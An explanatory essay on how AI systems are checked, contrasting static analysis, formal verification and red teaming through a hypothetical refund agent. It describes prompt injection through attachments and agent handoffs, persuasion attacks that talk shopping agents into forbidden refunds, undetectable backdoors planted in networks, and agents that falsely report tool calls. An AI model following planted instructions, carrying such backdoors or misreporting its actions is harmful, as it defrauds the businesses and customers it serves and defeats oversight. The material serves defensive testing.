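# Dynamic testing and red teaming of AI systems: what they show that static analysis cannot, and who must do them

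## What are static analysis, dynamic testing and red teaming?

Static analysis and dynamic testing are the two basic ways of checking software. In static analysis, people or tools examine a program without running it. In dynamic testing, they run it on chosen inputs and observe what it does. Red teaming, as AI companies and regulators mostly use the term, is dynamic testing in which people, or programs working on their behalf, try to make the system fail. These methods predate modern artificial intelligence (AI), and engineers have had to broaden some of the definitions to apply them to AI systems. The wording matters because a company that promises "testing" or "evaluation" can keep its promise and still leave whole classes of faults unexamined.

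### Two ways to check a program

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *static code analyzer* as a tool that analyses code without executing it, and a *dynamic code analyzer* as one that runs the program on a real or virtual processor and observes how it behaves. For spacecraft software, NASA's *An Introduction to Dynamic Analysis* also counts reviews, inspections and audits as static analysis. None of these static methods examines the finished program as it runs on the spacecraft's own hardware and responds to changing conditions.

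The short Python function below pays refunds for an online shop. It has two defects.

```python
DB_PASSWORD = "winter-2024"

def refund(customer, order_id, amount):
    order = load_order(order_id, DB_PASSWORD)
    if amount > 50 or amount > order.total:
        return "refused"
    pay(customer, amount)
    return "paid"
```

One defect is the password in the first line, which anyone with access to the code can read. A scanner that looks for hardcoded secrets will flag it, but a tester who only runs the function will probably never notice it, because the password works. The NIST document *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) recommends scanning for secrets and warns that dynamic testing is unlikely to uncover them.

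The other defect is that the function never checks whether the order belongs to the customer requesting the refund. A tester finds this by logging in as one customer, requesting a refund on another customer's order, and seeing the function pay it. An ordinary scanner misses this defect because every line is valid and the shop's ownership rule appears nowhere in the code. Black and colleagues list access control among the problems that are difficult for static tools.

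These misses are typical but not inevitable. A careful human reader could spot the missing check, and Black and colleagues suggest manual review of short, risky passages for this sort of question. The tester finds the fault only if she thinks of trying another customer's order. Only a tiny program can be run on every possible input, so dynamic testing of anything larger covers just a sample. Static analysis can cover some of the inputs that the tests leave out, but it produces false alarms, which are rare in dynamic testing.

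The two methods also inform each other. Black and colleagues give the example of software that must handle up to a million items, where the programmer has used one storage method for up to 100 items and another for more than 100. Tests with 99, 100 and 101 items are then worth running, but only someone who has read the code would know to choose them.

### Models, systems and agents

Checking AI involves more than checking a program. A model is the trained network alone. A language model, for example, takes in text and produces text. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and users. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps.

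Suppose the retailer repairs both defects in the refund function and then puts a language model in front of it. The resulting support agent reads customers' messages, looks up their order records, and may issue refunds of up to $50 each without asking a human. The model can issue refunds only because the retailer has connected it to a payment tool and written instructions on when to use it.

The $50 cap is a static rule, meaning a fixed condition that someone can check without running the system. Whether a particular customer deserved her $40 is not such a condition. The cap is also a safeguard, which is any measure meant to prevent harmful output or action. Other safeguards include filters and the training that leads a model to refuse certain requests.

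Agents can fail in ways that their answers do not reveal. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, lists several: an agent may claim to have used a tool when it has not, leave out a tool call that the rules require, or make its calls in the wrong order. The refund agent might tell a customer that it has sent her money when it has sent nothing. It might also pay the refund before looking up the order. In that second case, the customer sees the same message she would have seen if the agent had looked up the order first, so a tester has to compare the trace, the record of each tool call, with the retailer's rules.

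Testing the model alone is therefore a poor substitute for testing the system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that secure components can be vulnerable in combination, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. An easily fooled model may be tolerable if there is a $50 cap and a daily limit, but even a very reliable model is little help if the lookup tool returns other people's orders.

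The same shift widens static analysis, which for an AI system covers settings, permissions, documents and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) as well as code. Black and colleagues' 2021 standards concern executable programs and leave out configuration files and permissions. These are among the first things to inspect in the refund agent, because they determine which records it can read and whose money it can spend.

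### Benchmarks, red-team exercises, audits and monitoring

AI evaluation has no settled vocabulary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how leading AI organisations contradict one another even on the meaning of "uplift". Some use it for the help that a person gets from an AI system, while OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. The distinctions in the table are common but not universal.

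| Method | What it inspects | Does the system run? |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Code, settings, permissions, weights, documents | No |
| Benchmark | Outputs on a fixed set of questions or tasks | Yes, though often only the model |
| Red-team exercise | Behaviour under attacks that testers devise and adapt | Yes, often in a controlled environment |
| Audit | An organisation's compliance with stated requirements | Sometimes |
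| Live monitoring | Behaviour in real use | Yes, with real users |

A benchmark for the refund agent might consist of 500 prepared customer messages, each with the correct decision attached. Because the messages stay fixed, the retailer can compare this month's version of the agent with last month's. A red-team tester may start from a list, but also writes new messages in response to the agent's replies. For example, she poses as a customer, reads the refusal, and changes her story. The EU's AI Act uses the term "adversarial testing", which covers any testing meant to provoke failures, including red teaming.

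NASA's software handbook defines an audit as a formal review of compliance with requirements, such as specifications, safety standards and contracts. An auditor could establish, without sending the agent a message, that the retailer never trained its staff to handle disputed refunds, though its own policy requires it. Other audits do include tests, so a customer or regulator cannot tell from the word "audit" alone whether anyone ran the system. Live monitoring covers the system's use by real customers, which the other methods mostly do not. It can catch a pattern such as forty refunds to one address in a week, but only after the money has been paid out.

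Benchmarks and red teaming overlap in practice. Red teaming used to yield mainly descriptions of weaknesses and the attacks that exposed them. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), testers increasingly use it to produce numbers, above all the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the failure in question. A team that sends a fixed list of hostile prompts to a model and reports a percentage has more or less run a benchmark. Both methods also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out everything a model can do or tends to do.

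### From war games to AI

Red teaming began as a military practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, later ran Cold War simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In 2003, the Defense Science Board still described the term in its current sense as relatively new in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*.

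The board, which advises the Pentagon, used the term broadly. A red team could play the enemy, act as devil's advocate or supply independent judgment, as long as an organisation had set it up to challenge the organisation's own plans. One of the board's examples of failure is the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the battle of Midway in 1942. The admiral presiding over the war game set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against his side. Somebody asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, and got a vague reply. The planners did nothing about the threat, and in the battle enemy carriers did appear there.

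Computer security adopted the practice under the name "tiger teams". By the early 1970s, these teams were breaking into computer systems to show that they were insecure, and every known attempt had succeeded. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) nonetheless doubted their value, because results depended heavily on who was on the team, and if a team ever failed to get in, one could conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown". The National Security Agency formed red teams for classified systems in the 1980s, and its staff played the attackers in mock cyberattacks during a Pentagon exercise in June 1997.

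*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might abuse AI, proposed applying red teaming to AI and raised the question of how far the skills for undermining AI systems overlap with those for building them. Perez and colleagues later showed, as summarised in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, that one language model could write adversarial tests for another and find failures that people struggle to find by hand. AI red teaming became more widely known after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

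President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), then officially defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". According to the order, this testing often takes place in a controlled environment with the developer's cooperation, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of it. The order's examples of flaws include discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse.

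The 2023 executive order defined red teaming more widely than security professionals, who usually mean a team that imitates an attacker against an organisation's defences. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* pointed out that red teaming under the order need not concern security or involve an attack. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He signed another on 23 January, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, whose definitions section covers only "artificial intelligence". The working definition that Majumdar and colleagues offered in 2025 is still close to a paraphrase of the 2023 wording.

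### Is testing AI a new discipline?

In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), Spring and Bawa, two officials of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argued that AI red teaming is part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that software engineers have practised for more than four decades. They define it more narrowly than the executive order did, as evaluation by a third party.

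Much of their case consists of precedents. Faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s, so the potential to injure someone does not set AI apart, as people sometimes say it does. The fault was a race condition, in which operations unpredictably run in the wrong order, and which engineers find hard to reproduce. Software that faces situations its designers did not foresee is not new either. Automated braking, for example, has to cope with unexpected pedestrians and slick roads.

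Their reply to the point about variability is weaker. AI systems often give different answers to the same input, so one trial is weak evidence of how a system behaves. Spring and Bawa answer that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic" and cite Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But the theorem is about the limits of analysis, and it applies even to programs that do exactly the same thing every time. Race conditions are the better example, but in most software they are a defect to remove, whereas variation in a language model is usually intended.

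Those who want a separate discipline base their case on such differences. Sinha and colleagues, who disagree, report that these advocates propose separate centres for disclosing AI vulnerabilities, separate bounty programmes, and freedom from a cybersecurity framework that might impose the wrong structure on a fast-moving field. Work that takes no side on institutions also gives some support for using different methods. Black and colleagues list machine learning, along with cryptography and control systems, as software that needs specialised testing beyond their minimum. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, cites a finding that most security tests for language models treat each run in isolation, although the models' behaviour varies and results should be pooled over many runs. If the refund agent pays out wrongly in one conversation out of fifty, a single test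 will miss the fault 98 percent of the time.

Sinha and colleagues take a middle position, that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They accept that AI systems fail in ways people do not predict and that these failures are often hard to explain, but they worry about AI and cyber red teams working separately. A real attacker would target either the AI component or the rest of the system, whichever was easier. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and the AI papers omitted standard stages such as scanning and vulnerability analysis.

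Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that AI red teaming has narrowed to a search for flaws in models. They want it to start before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. That is closer to the Defense Science Board's idea of a red team, and a retailer might well benefit from being asked why software should issue refunds. But running the agent will not answer that question, and most of the current dispute over testing is about red teaming in the narrower sense.

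The two camps disagree less about technique than they seem to. Spring and Bawa concede that AI testing needs its own tools and benchmarks, and their opponents would probably accept that the refund function needs an ordinary security test. The difference that seems hardest to dispute is whether a flaw can be fixed once a test finds it. One added line of code permanently fixes the ownership defect, but there may be no equivalent fix if a tester talks the agent into an undeserved refund. Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, and that researchers have made little progress in over a decade on images altered to fool a classifier. Conventional security has a few similar cases, such as the Spectre flaws in modern processors. The industry handles them by blocking known attacks and adding defences around the weak part, as the $50 cap does for the refund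 agent.

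## What can static analysis establish about an AI system, and where does it stop?

Static analysis can establish facts about the parts of an AI system, such as what a file contains, which tools an agent can call, and whether a rule in ordinary code holds for every input. It can also prove how small neural networks will behave. It is much less useful for predicting how a language model will answer a customer nobody anticipated, and researchers disagree about how much of that gap mathematical proof could eventually close.

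### What a pass guarantees

Before the refund agent answers its first customer, the retailer could carry out every check in this table.

| Static check | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of the model file | The file contains none of the malicious code that the scanner looks for | New kinds of malicious code, and anything the weights themselves do |
| Dependency review | No listed component has a known vulnerability | Vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet |
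| Configuration review | The settings match the retailer's policy on the day of the review | Later changes |
| Tool permissions | The agent can call only the tools on its list | How it uses them |
| Training-data review | The data lacks the material that reviewers searched for | What the model learned from the rest |
| Document review | The retailer has written down a policy or plan | Whether anyone follows it |
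| Formal verification | No input in a stated range breaks a stated property | Other inputs and other properties |
| Inspection of weights | The weights match a trusted copy, or lack a known suspicious pattern | Unknown patterns |

Some of these guarantees are strong. If the agent has no tool that can delete an order, no message can make it delete one. A training-data review gives a weaker guarantee. Reviewers can remove customers' addresses or known examples of fraud before training, but the review does not show what the model will infer from the remaining text. Document review, which is all that some audits include, is even further removed from the running system.

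File scans matter because opening a model file can run code. The main risk comes from pickle, a file format of the Python programming language. *PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle was common among the most popular models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that existing defences were either insecure or unusable for a substantial fraction of those models. Its own defence, which analyses programs to determine what a model file may do, blocked all known attacks in the malicious models tested and still loaded most of the harmless ones. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) examined the scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files and found that one of them missed some malicious test files, depending on the file format. Even a perfect scan would only protect the retailer's computers and would not show whether the model gives away refunds.

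### Proofs about small networks

In formal verification, software proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in some range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied it to 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn. The tool searches for an input that breaks a given rule and either finds one or proves that none exists.

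Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. Proving a rule about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and the tool ran out of time on the other four. On one network, the tool found an input that broke an intended rule, confirming a fault already seen in simulations.

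Verification has improved since then, but it has not reached the models inside most agents. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Most networks in the competition had fewer than ten million parameters (mainly weights), and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million. The network for classifying sentences had about 4,000. Even a small language model today has several billion.

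The competition also exposed a problem with rounding. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Earlier rules allowed for this with a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. One tool could prove the exact property while another found an input that broke only a slightly looser version. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but they accept that the verdict on an input very close to the boundary can still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

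### Rice's theorem and the cost of checking

Sceptics of static analysis often appeal to Rice's theorem, which Spring and Bawa cited for a different purpose. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If such a property is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

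Suppose the retailer had a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever pay out $60. For any other program, we could write a new one that runs it to the end and then pays out $60. The new program pays out only if the other one finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

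*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) bases part of its argument on this theorem, but the theorem does not directly apply to the model in the refund agent. It covers all programs, including those that run forever and accept inputs of any length. A network with fixed weights performs a limited number of operations on an input of limited length, and then stops. Because the number of possible inputs is finite, a checker could in principle try them all, but in practice there are too many. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has 100,000 possible values, there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens.

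Rice's theorem also does not stop anyone from proving something about one particular program, or from using a restricted programming language in which every valid program has the desired property. The theorem becomes relevant again if the agent is allowed to write its own programs and run them without limits on time or memory, since no general checker could vet them all.

Katz and colleagues proved a result that applies to finite networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They considered properties made of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, such as "the order total is below 20 and the refund is above 50". Deciding whether any input satisfies such a property is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would yield fast methods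 for all.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle is to find values of true and false that satisfy a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". True counts as 1 and false as 0. If a, b and c are the values of the three alternatives, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

which is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 otherwise. It then adds up the results. With n clauses, the sum reaches n only if every clause is satisfied. A tool that could quickly check every such network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and this puzzle is already known to be NP-complete.

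This result describes the worst case. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so 300 of them allow up to 2^300 combinations, but the tool could ignore most of these for the aircraft networks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the result as a reason to doubt that a general procedure could certify that an AI system will act as people intend in open-ended use, but concedes that restricted systems and properties may be easier to verify. This reading seems right, because complexity theory counts against a universal checker for language models but gives the retailer no reason to stop trying to prove properties of its refund function.

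### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptography poses a more direct challenge to the inspection of weights. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour on inputs carrying a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it, and it could sell this service to applicants.

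If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any model. The altered model behaves normally unless it finds a valid digital signature in tiny details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. As long as the signature scheme is secure, no one without the signing key can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original differ. This is a limit on dynamic testing, since someone who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

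The result about inspection is narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor, even if the bank has the weights and the training data, but only for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer and for random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple model on randomly transformed data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses, so a training-data review would find nothing. The proof for random Fourier features also assumes that certain problems about lattices, which also underlie newer kinds of encryption, are hard to solve. The proof for ReLU networks assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a random graph.

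Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this kind of result to networks with many layers. Their result requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that later layers not stretch or shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range. Under those conditions, the honest and backdoored models are almost identical statistically, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell them apart. Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where someone without the key can do better than the person who holds it.

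None of this shows that the language model in a commercial agent could hide such a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues mention constructions for some language models, but these rely on cryptographic tools that are far too inefficient for practical use.

Defenders have better prospects against the kind of backdoor that researchers have studied most in language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Such an attack works only if the training procedure can learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the trigger too. Kaneko tested this on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving attacker and defender the same budget. The attacker could install the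 backdoor and the defender could reconstruct it when the trigger was easy to learn, but neither could when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

The defender still needs examples that set off the trigger. Kaneko notes that in practice these come from red teaming or from investigating an incident. Reconstructing the trigger from the weights therefore depends on behavior someone first saw when the model ran.

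Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could avoid the need for detection by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a proof that the company used them. This works if the company only rents out computing power, but it is much less useful if the bank also depends on the company's expertise, as most buyers of AI models do.

### Why a refund agent is hard to check on paper

The retailer's instructions tell its AI agent to refund damaged goods and to refuse customers who have simply changed their minds. A reviewer can read those instructions, but no line of code carries them out. Whether the agent follows them depends on the model's billions of weights, and nobody can yet work out from the weights what the model will do when a customer says that her vase arrived "sort of damaged".

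A proof also needs a formally stated property, and many of the properties that matter most have no formal definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues for far more use of proof in AI safety, discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well enough until a system starts to optimise for that substitute.

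The retailer could ask a language model to translate its written policy into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations often get the meaning wrong, even though the syntax is usually right. A valid proof based on a mistranslated policy can still give false assurance.

A language model's answers also vary because most models choose their words partly at random, but analysis is still possible. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites a method that computes guaranteed bounds on how likely a model's output is to satisfy certain rules, such as using the correct format or not leaking personal information. The method requires someone to state the rule, which is hard for a condition such as "the customer deserved it".

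The system also keeps changing after static analysis. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical complaints system for an Indian government office, in which one agent reads the complaints and passes summaries to others. An attachment contains an instruction to pay a refund, and once the instruction has been summarized, the receiving agent cannot tell it from an official's request. A reviewer could not have caught this by reading the attachment, because it did not exist at the time of the review. An agent's memory creates the same problem more slowly, since text it stores today may affect what it does next month.

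Even the list of tools can change. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, an agent discovers what a server offers when it connects. The retailer can restrict the agent to an approved list, which is a sensible static rule. But Darapaneni and colleagues warn that a server can describe one tool and implement another, and the protocol cannot prove that the description is true.

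### Forty refunds

Once the refund function has the missing ownership check, a static tool can prove that its two limits, $50 and the order's total, hold for every input. But if a customer with a $50 order asks the agent for a refund forty times, the function pays her $2,000. Each request concerns her own order and stays within both limits, and the function doesn't check what it has already paid.

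A daily cap would stop her:

```python
if amount > 50 or refunded_today(customer) + amount > 100:
    return "refused"
```

A static tool can check this line just as well as the old one, but someone has to realise that the shop needs it. An experienced reviewer might do so without running the system, since limits on running totals are common in payment systems. A tester who plays a greedy customer will find the problem by asking twice, and may then think of variants the reviewer missed, such as opening ten accounts or making some requests just before midnight and the rest just after.

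The daily cap can fail too. If the retailer adds a second agent with its own count, it in effect doubles the cap. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a case in which two agents each stay within their own limit but together spend more than their owner authorised. They propose applying the limit to the total across all agents.

### A handoff that passes the check

Agents often pass work to one another, and a static rule can govern these handoffs as well. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that the receiving agent should hold only rights that the sender has. A few lines of code compare the two agents' rights, remove any that the sender lacks, and record what they removed. In the complaints system, this blocks the planted refund because the agent that passes on the request has no right to make payments.

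A simple model with made-up inputs illustrates the benefit. If each handoff has an 8 percent chance of requesting too much authority, 48.7 percent of tasks end in an unauthorised action after eight handoffs. The figure drops to about 3.2 percent if the comparison catches 95 percent of excessive requests, and to 0.3 percent if a further check on the final action catches 90 percent of what remains. These percentages are not estimates for any real system. The model also includes a different failure, in which agents gradually misinterpret the task without requesting extra authority. This affects 34 percent of tasks after eight handoffs, and the permission checks do not reduce it.

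The check compares lists of rights, but the same right can mean different things to different agents. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore suggest that red teams try to construct a handoff that passes the check and still gives the receiver more effective authority, either by combining tools or by exploiting what a parameter means. They do not report a real case, but suppose the refund agent has the right to "pay up to $50", which its tool applies to a whole order. It hands this right to a payments agent, whose tool applies the limit to each item. The lists match, but the payments agent can now pay $250 on an order of five items. A reviewer would find the difference by comparing the code of both tools, and a tester would find it the first time she tried an order with several items.

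### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Static analysis can avoid much of this problem, because the retailer does not have to predict the model if it can prove that the surrounding code will block every forbidden action. Moon and Varshney compare this approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails. Their proof treats the model as a box that may request any available action at any time, so it makes no assumption about the model's training, abilities or intentions.

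Moon and Varshney proved that PocketFlow, a small agent framework, never produces a forbidden effect. An agent framework is the ordinary software through which the model acts. They first proved that no sequence of requests can lead an abstract version of the framework to a forbidden effect. They then proved that every step the real framework can take matches a step in the abstract version, so the real framework can't produce a forbidden effect either. They checked the proof with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

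A proof of this kind for the refund agent's daily cap would be stronger evidence than any number of failed attempts to break it. For limits that someone can state precisely and enforce in code, static analysis is the better method, provided its assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified code. If an old script on the server gives it another route to the payment system, the proof does not cover that route. The proof also does not cover faults in the operating system or the hardware, and Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed Linux flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. They also exclude properties of content, such as truthfulness, so a proven cap does not stop the agent from reporting refunds it never made. A valid proof of the original $50 cap would not have prevented the forty refunds.

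*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. The paper also concludes that no current approach to verifying agents is simultaneously sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the rules and compatible with useful work.

### Guaranteed safe AI

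Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove claims about the consequences of an AI system's actions as well as the actions themselves. In their programme, guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a guaranteed bound on the probability that it doesn't. Either result depends on the world model being right.

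They think tests alone are too weak for systems that could do serious damage. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, for instance, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They place automated red teaming at level 4 on their 0-to-10 scale of verification methods, and strong guarantees require level 8 or above.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. For the refund agent, the model would have to include customers, some of whom lie. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include a bound on its error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The formula is sound, but the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. With an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, the guaranteed probability after 1,000 steps is only about 37 percent.

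They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair point, and testers also make assumptions, such as that their test conversations resemble real ones. But someone still has to check whether the world model is accurate. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, accepts that a proof can settle questions within its formal boundary, but argues that learned world models shift the work of checking against reality without removing it.

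The programme has gained some support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and predicts that AI coding agents will make it much cheaper. There are signs that this is happening. Over two months, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did most of the work on the tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition. Moon and Varshney also used language models to draft the specification and proof for PocketFlow.

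Making proofs easier to produce will help most where people already know what they want to forbid. The near-term projects that Dalrymple and colleagues propose are of this kind. They include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

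## How is a deployed AI system red-teamed?

A red team decides what harm to look for, attacks a faithful copy of the deployed system, and scores the results. It reports a ranked list of faults, then attacks again once someone has fixed them. With an agent, much of the extra work is checking what the system did as well as what it wrote.

### Deciding what to look for

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. A team that starts from a catalogue of known attacks is more likely to report findings that have little to do with real risk. It may also waste time. For example, small models often cannot read base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, so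 there is little point in testing them with instructions encoded that way.

For the refund agent, the harms include paying the wrong person, paying undeserved claims, revealing another customer's address, and turning away customers who are owed money. The last is easy to forget because it involves no attacker. Microsoft's team plays ordinary users as well as attackers. For example, it has posed as people in distress who turn to a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

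The team also has to decide how much its adversary knows. A retailer that publishes its refund policy, for example, should assume that dishonest customers have read it. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker that reads a company's policy and uses it to plan how to deceive the company's agent. When GPT-4o played an airline's customer-service agent, this attacker obtained a forbidden action in 70 percent of attempts. A simulated customer who asked for the same things without any strategy succeeded in 42.5 percent. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the comparison still shows how much safer an agent can look when testers use no strategy.

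Before the attacks begin, the retailer and the testers agree which systems and accounts the testers may touch, how much money the tests may move, and who can stop them. They also agree on minimum coverage. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, recommends listing every untested threat as a separate finding, because a reader may well assume that the system passed any test the report doesn't mention.

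### Building a faithful copy

The test system should have the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings as the one customers use. OWASP also recommends sending attacks by the same route as real messages, so that they pass through the same filters. A common shortcut is to send them straight to the model. This can make the product look less secure than it is, if a filter would have stopped the attack, or more secure than it is, if the weakness lies outside the model.

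One of Microsoft's cases is an example of the second problem. A video-processing application used an outdated software component, and an attacker could exploit it with a specially made video file to reach the company's internal resources. The exploit did not involve the language model. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

To test whether the agent follows instructions in a customer's attachment, a tester should upload the file as a customer would. Pasting its text into the chat tests a different input path. If the agent searches a document store, OWASP suggests first checking that the search returns the planted document, and only then whether the agent follows its instructions. Testers should also query the store directly with different customers' credentials. The store fails if it returns one customer's records to another, even if the model then doesn't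 use them.

Before attacking, the team checks that the safeguards work on ordinary requests. If the daily cap was never switched on, the retailer can't learn from an attack that exceeds it whether a working cap would have stopped the attack. These preparations produce a test environment and a record of its configuration. A common fault is a dummy payment tool that accepts requests the real one would reject, or the reverse.

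### Generating attempts

A human tester writes a message, reads the reply and tries something else. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes an automated version, which usually involves three models. An attack model writes the messages, the target responds, and a judge model decides whether the response counts as a failure. More adaptive systems use the result to plan the next attempt. Newer models are better judges, but they often refuse to write attacks, so testers tend to use older models to write them.

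The closest published match to the refund agent is *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a shop with 33 tools and a written policy. A language model plays a customer who wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund onto a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. The model is given a story, a personality and persuasion tactics, and it changes its approach in response to the agent's replies. It can't see the policy or the agent's tools.

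Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the six models tested, failing 28 percent of the time. GPT-5.6-SOL failed 36 percent of the time, and Mistral-Large-3 did worst at 48 percent. The average across the six was 39 percent. Four general-purpose attack methods, tried on the same tasks, caused failures about 22 percent of the time on average. A team that relies on such attacks and doesn't write stories for its own product may miss nearly half of the failures it could have found.

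The order of events in a conversation also matters. When the customer first completed an honest, unrelated task, the average failure rate rose to 56 percent. The added length alone does not seem to explain the rise. In conversations of similar length, Hashemi Rad and colleagues found that two of the models failed 57 percent of the time with the honest task and 40 percent without it. Repeating the full policy just before the attack did not help on the two models where they tried it. Testers who open every conversation with the suspicious request will miss this weakness.

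### Scoring actions as well as words

Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish testing a language model for harmful text from testing an agent for harmful action. For the second, testers need the trace of tool calls and the state of the records afterwards.

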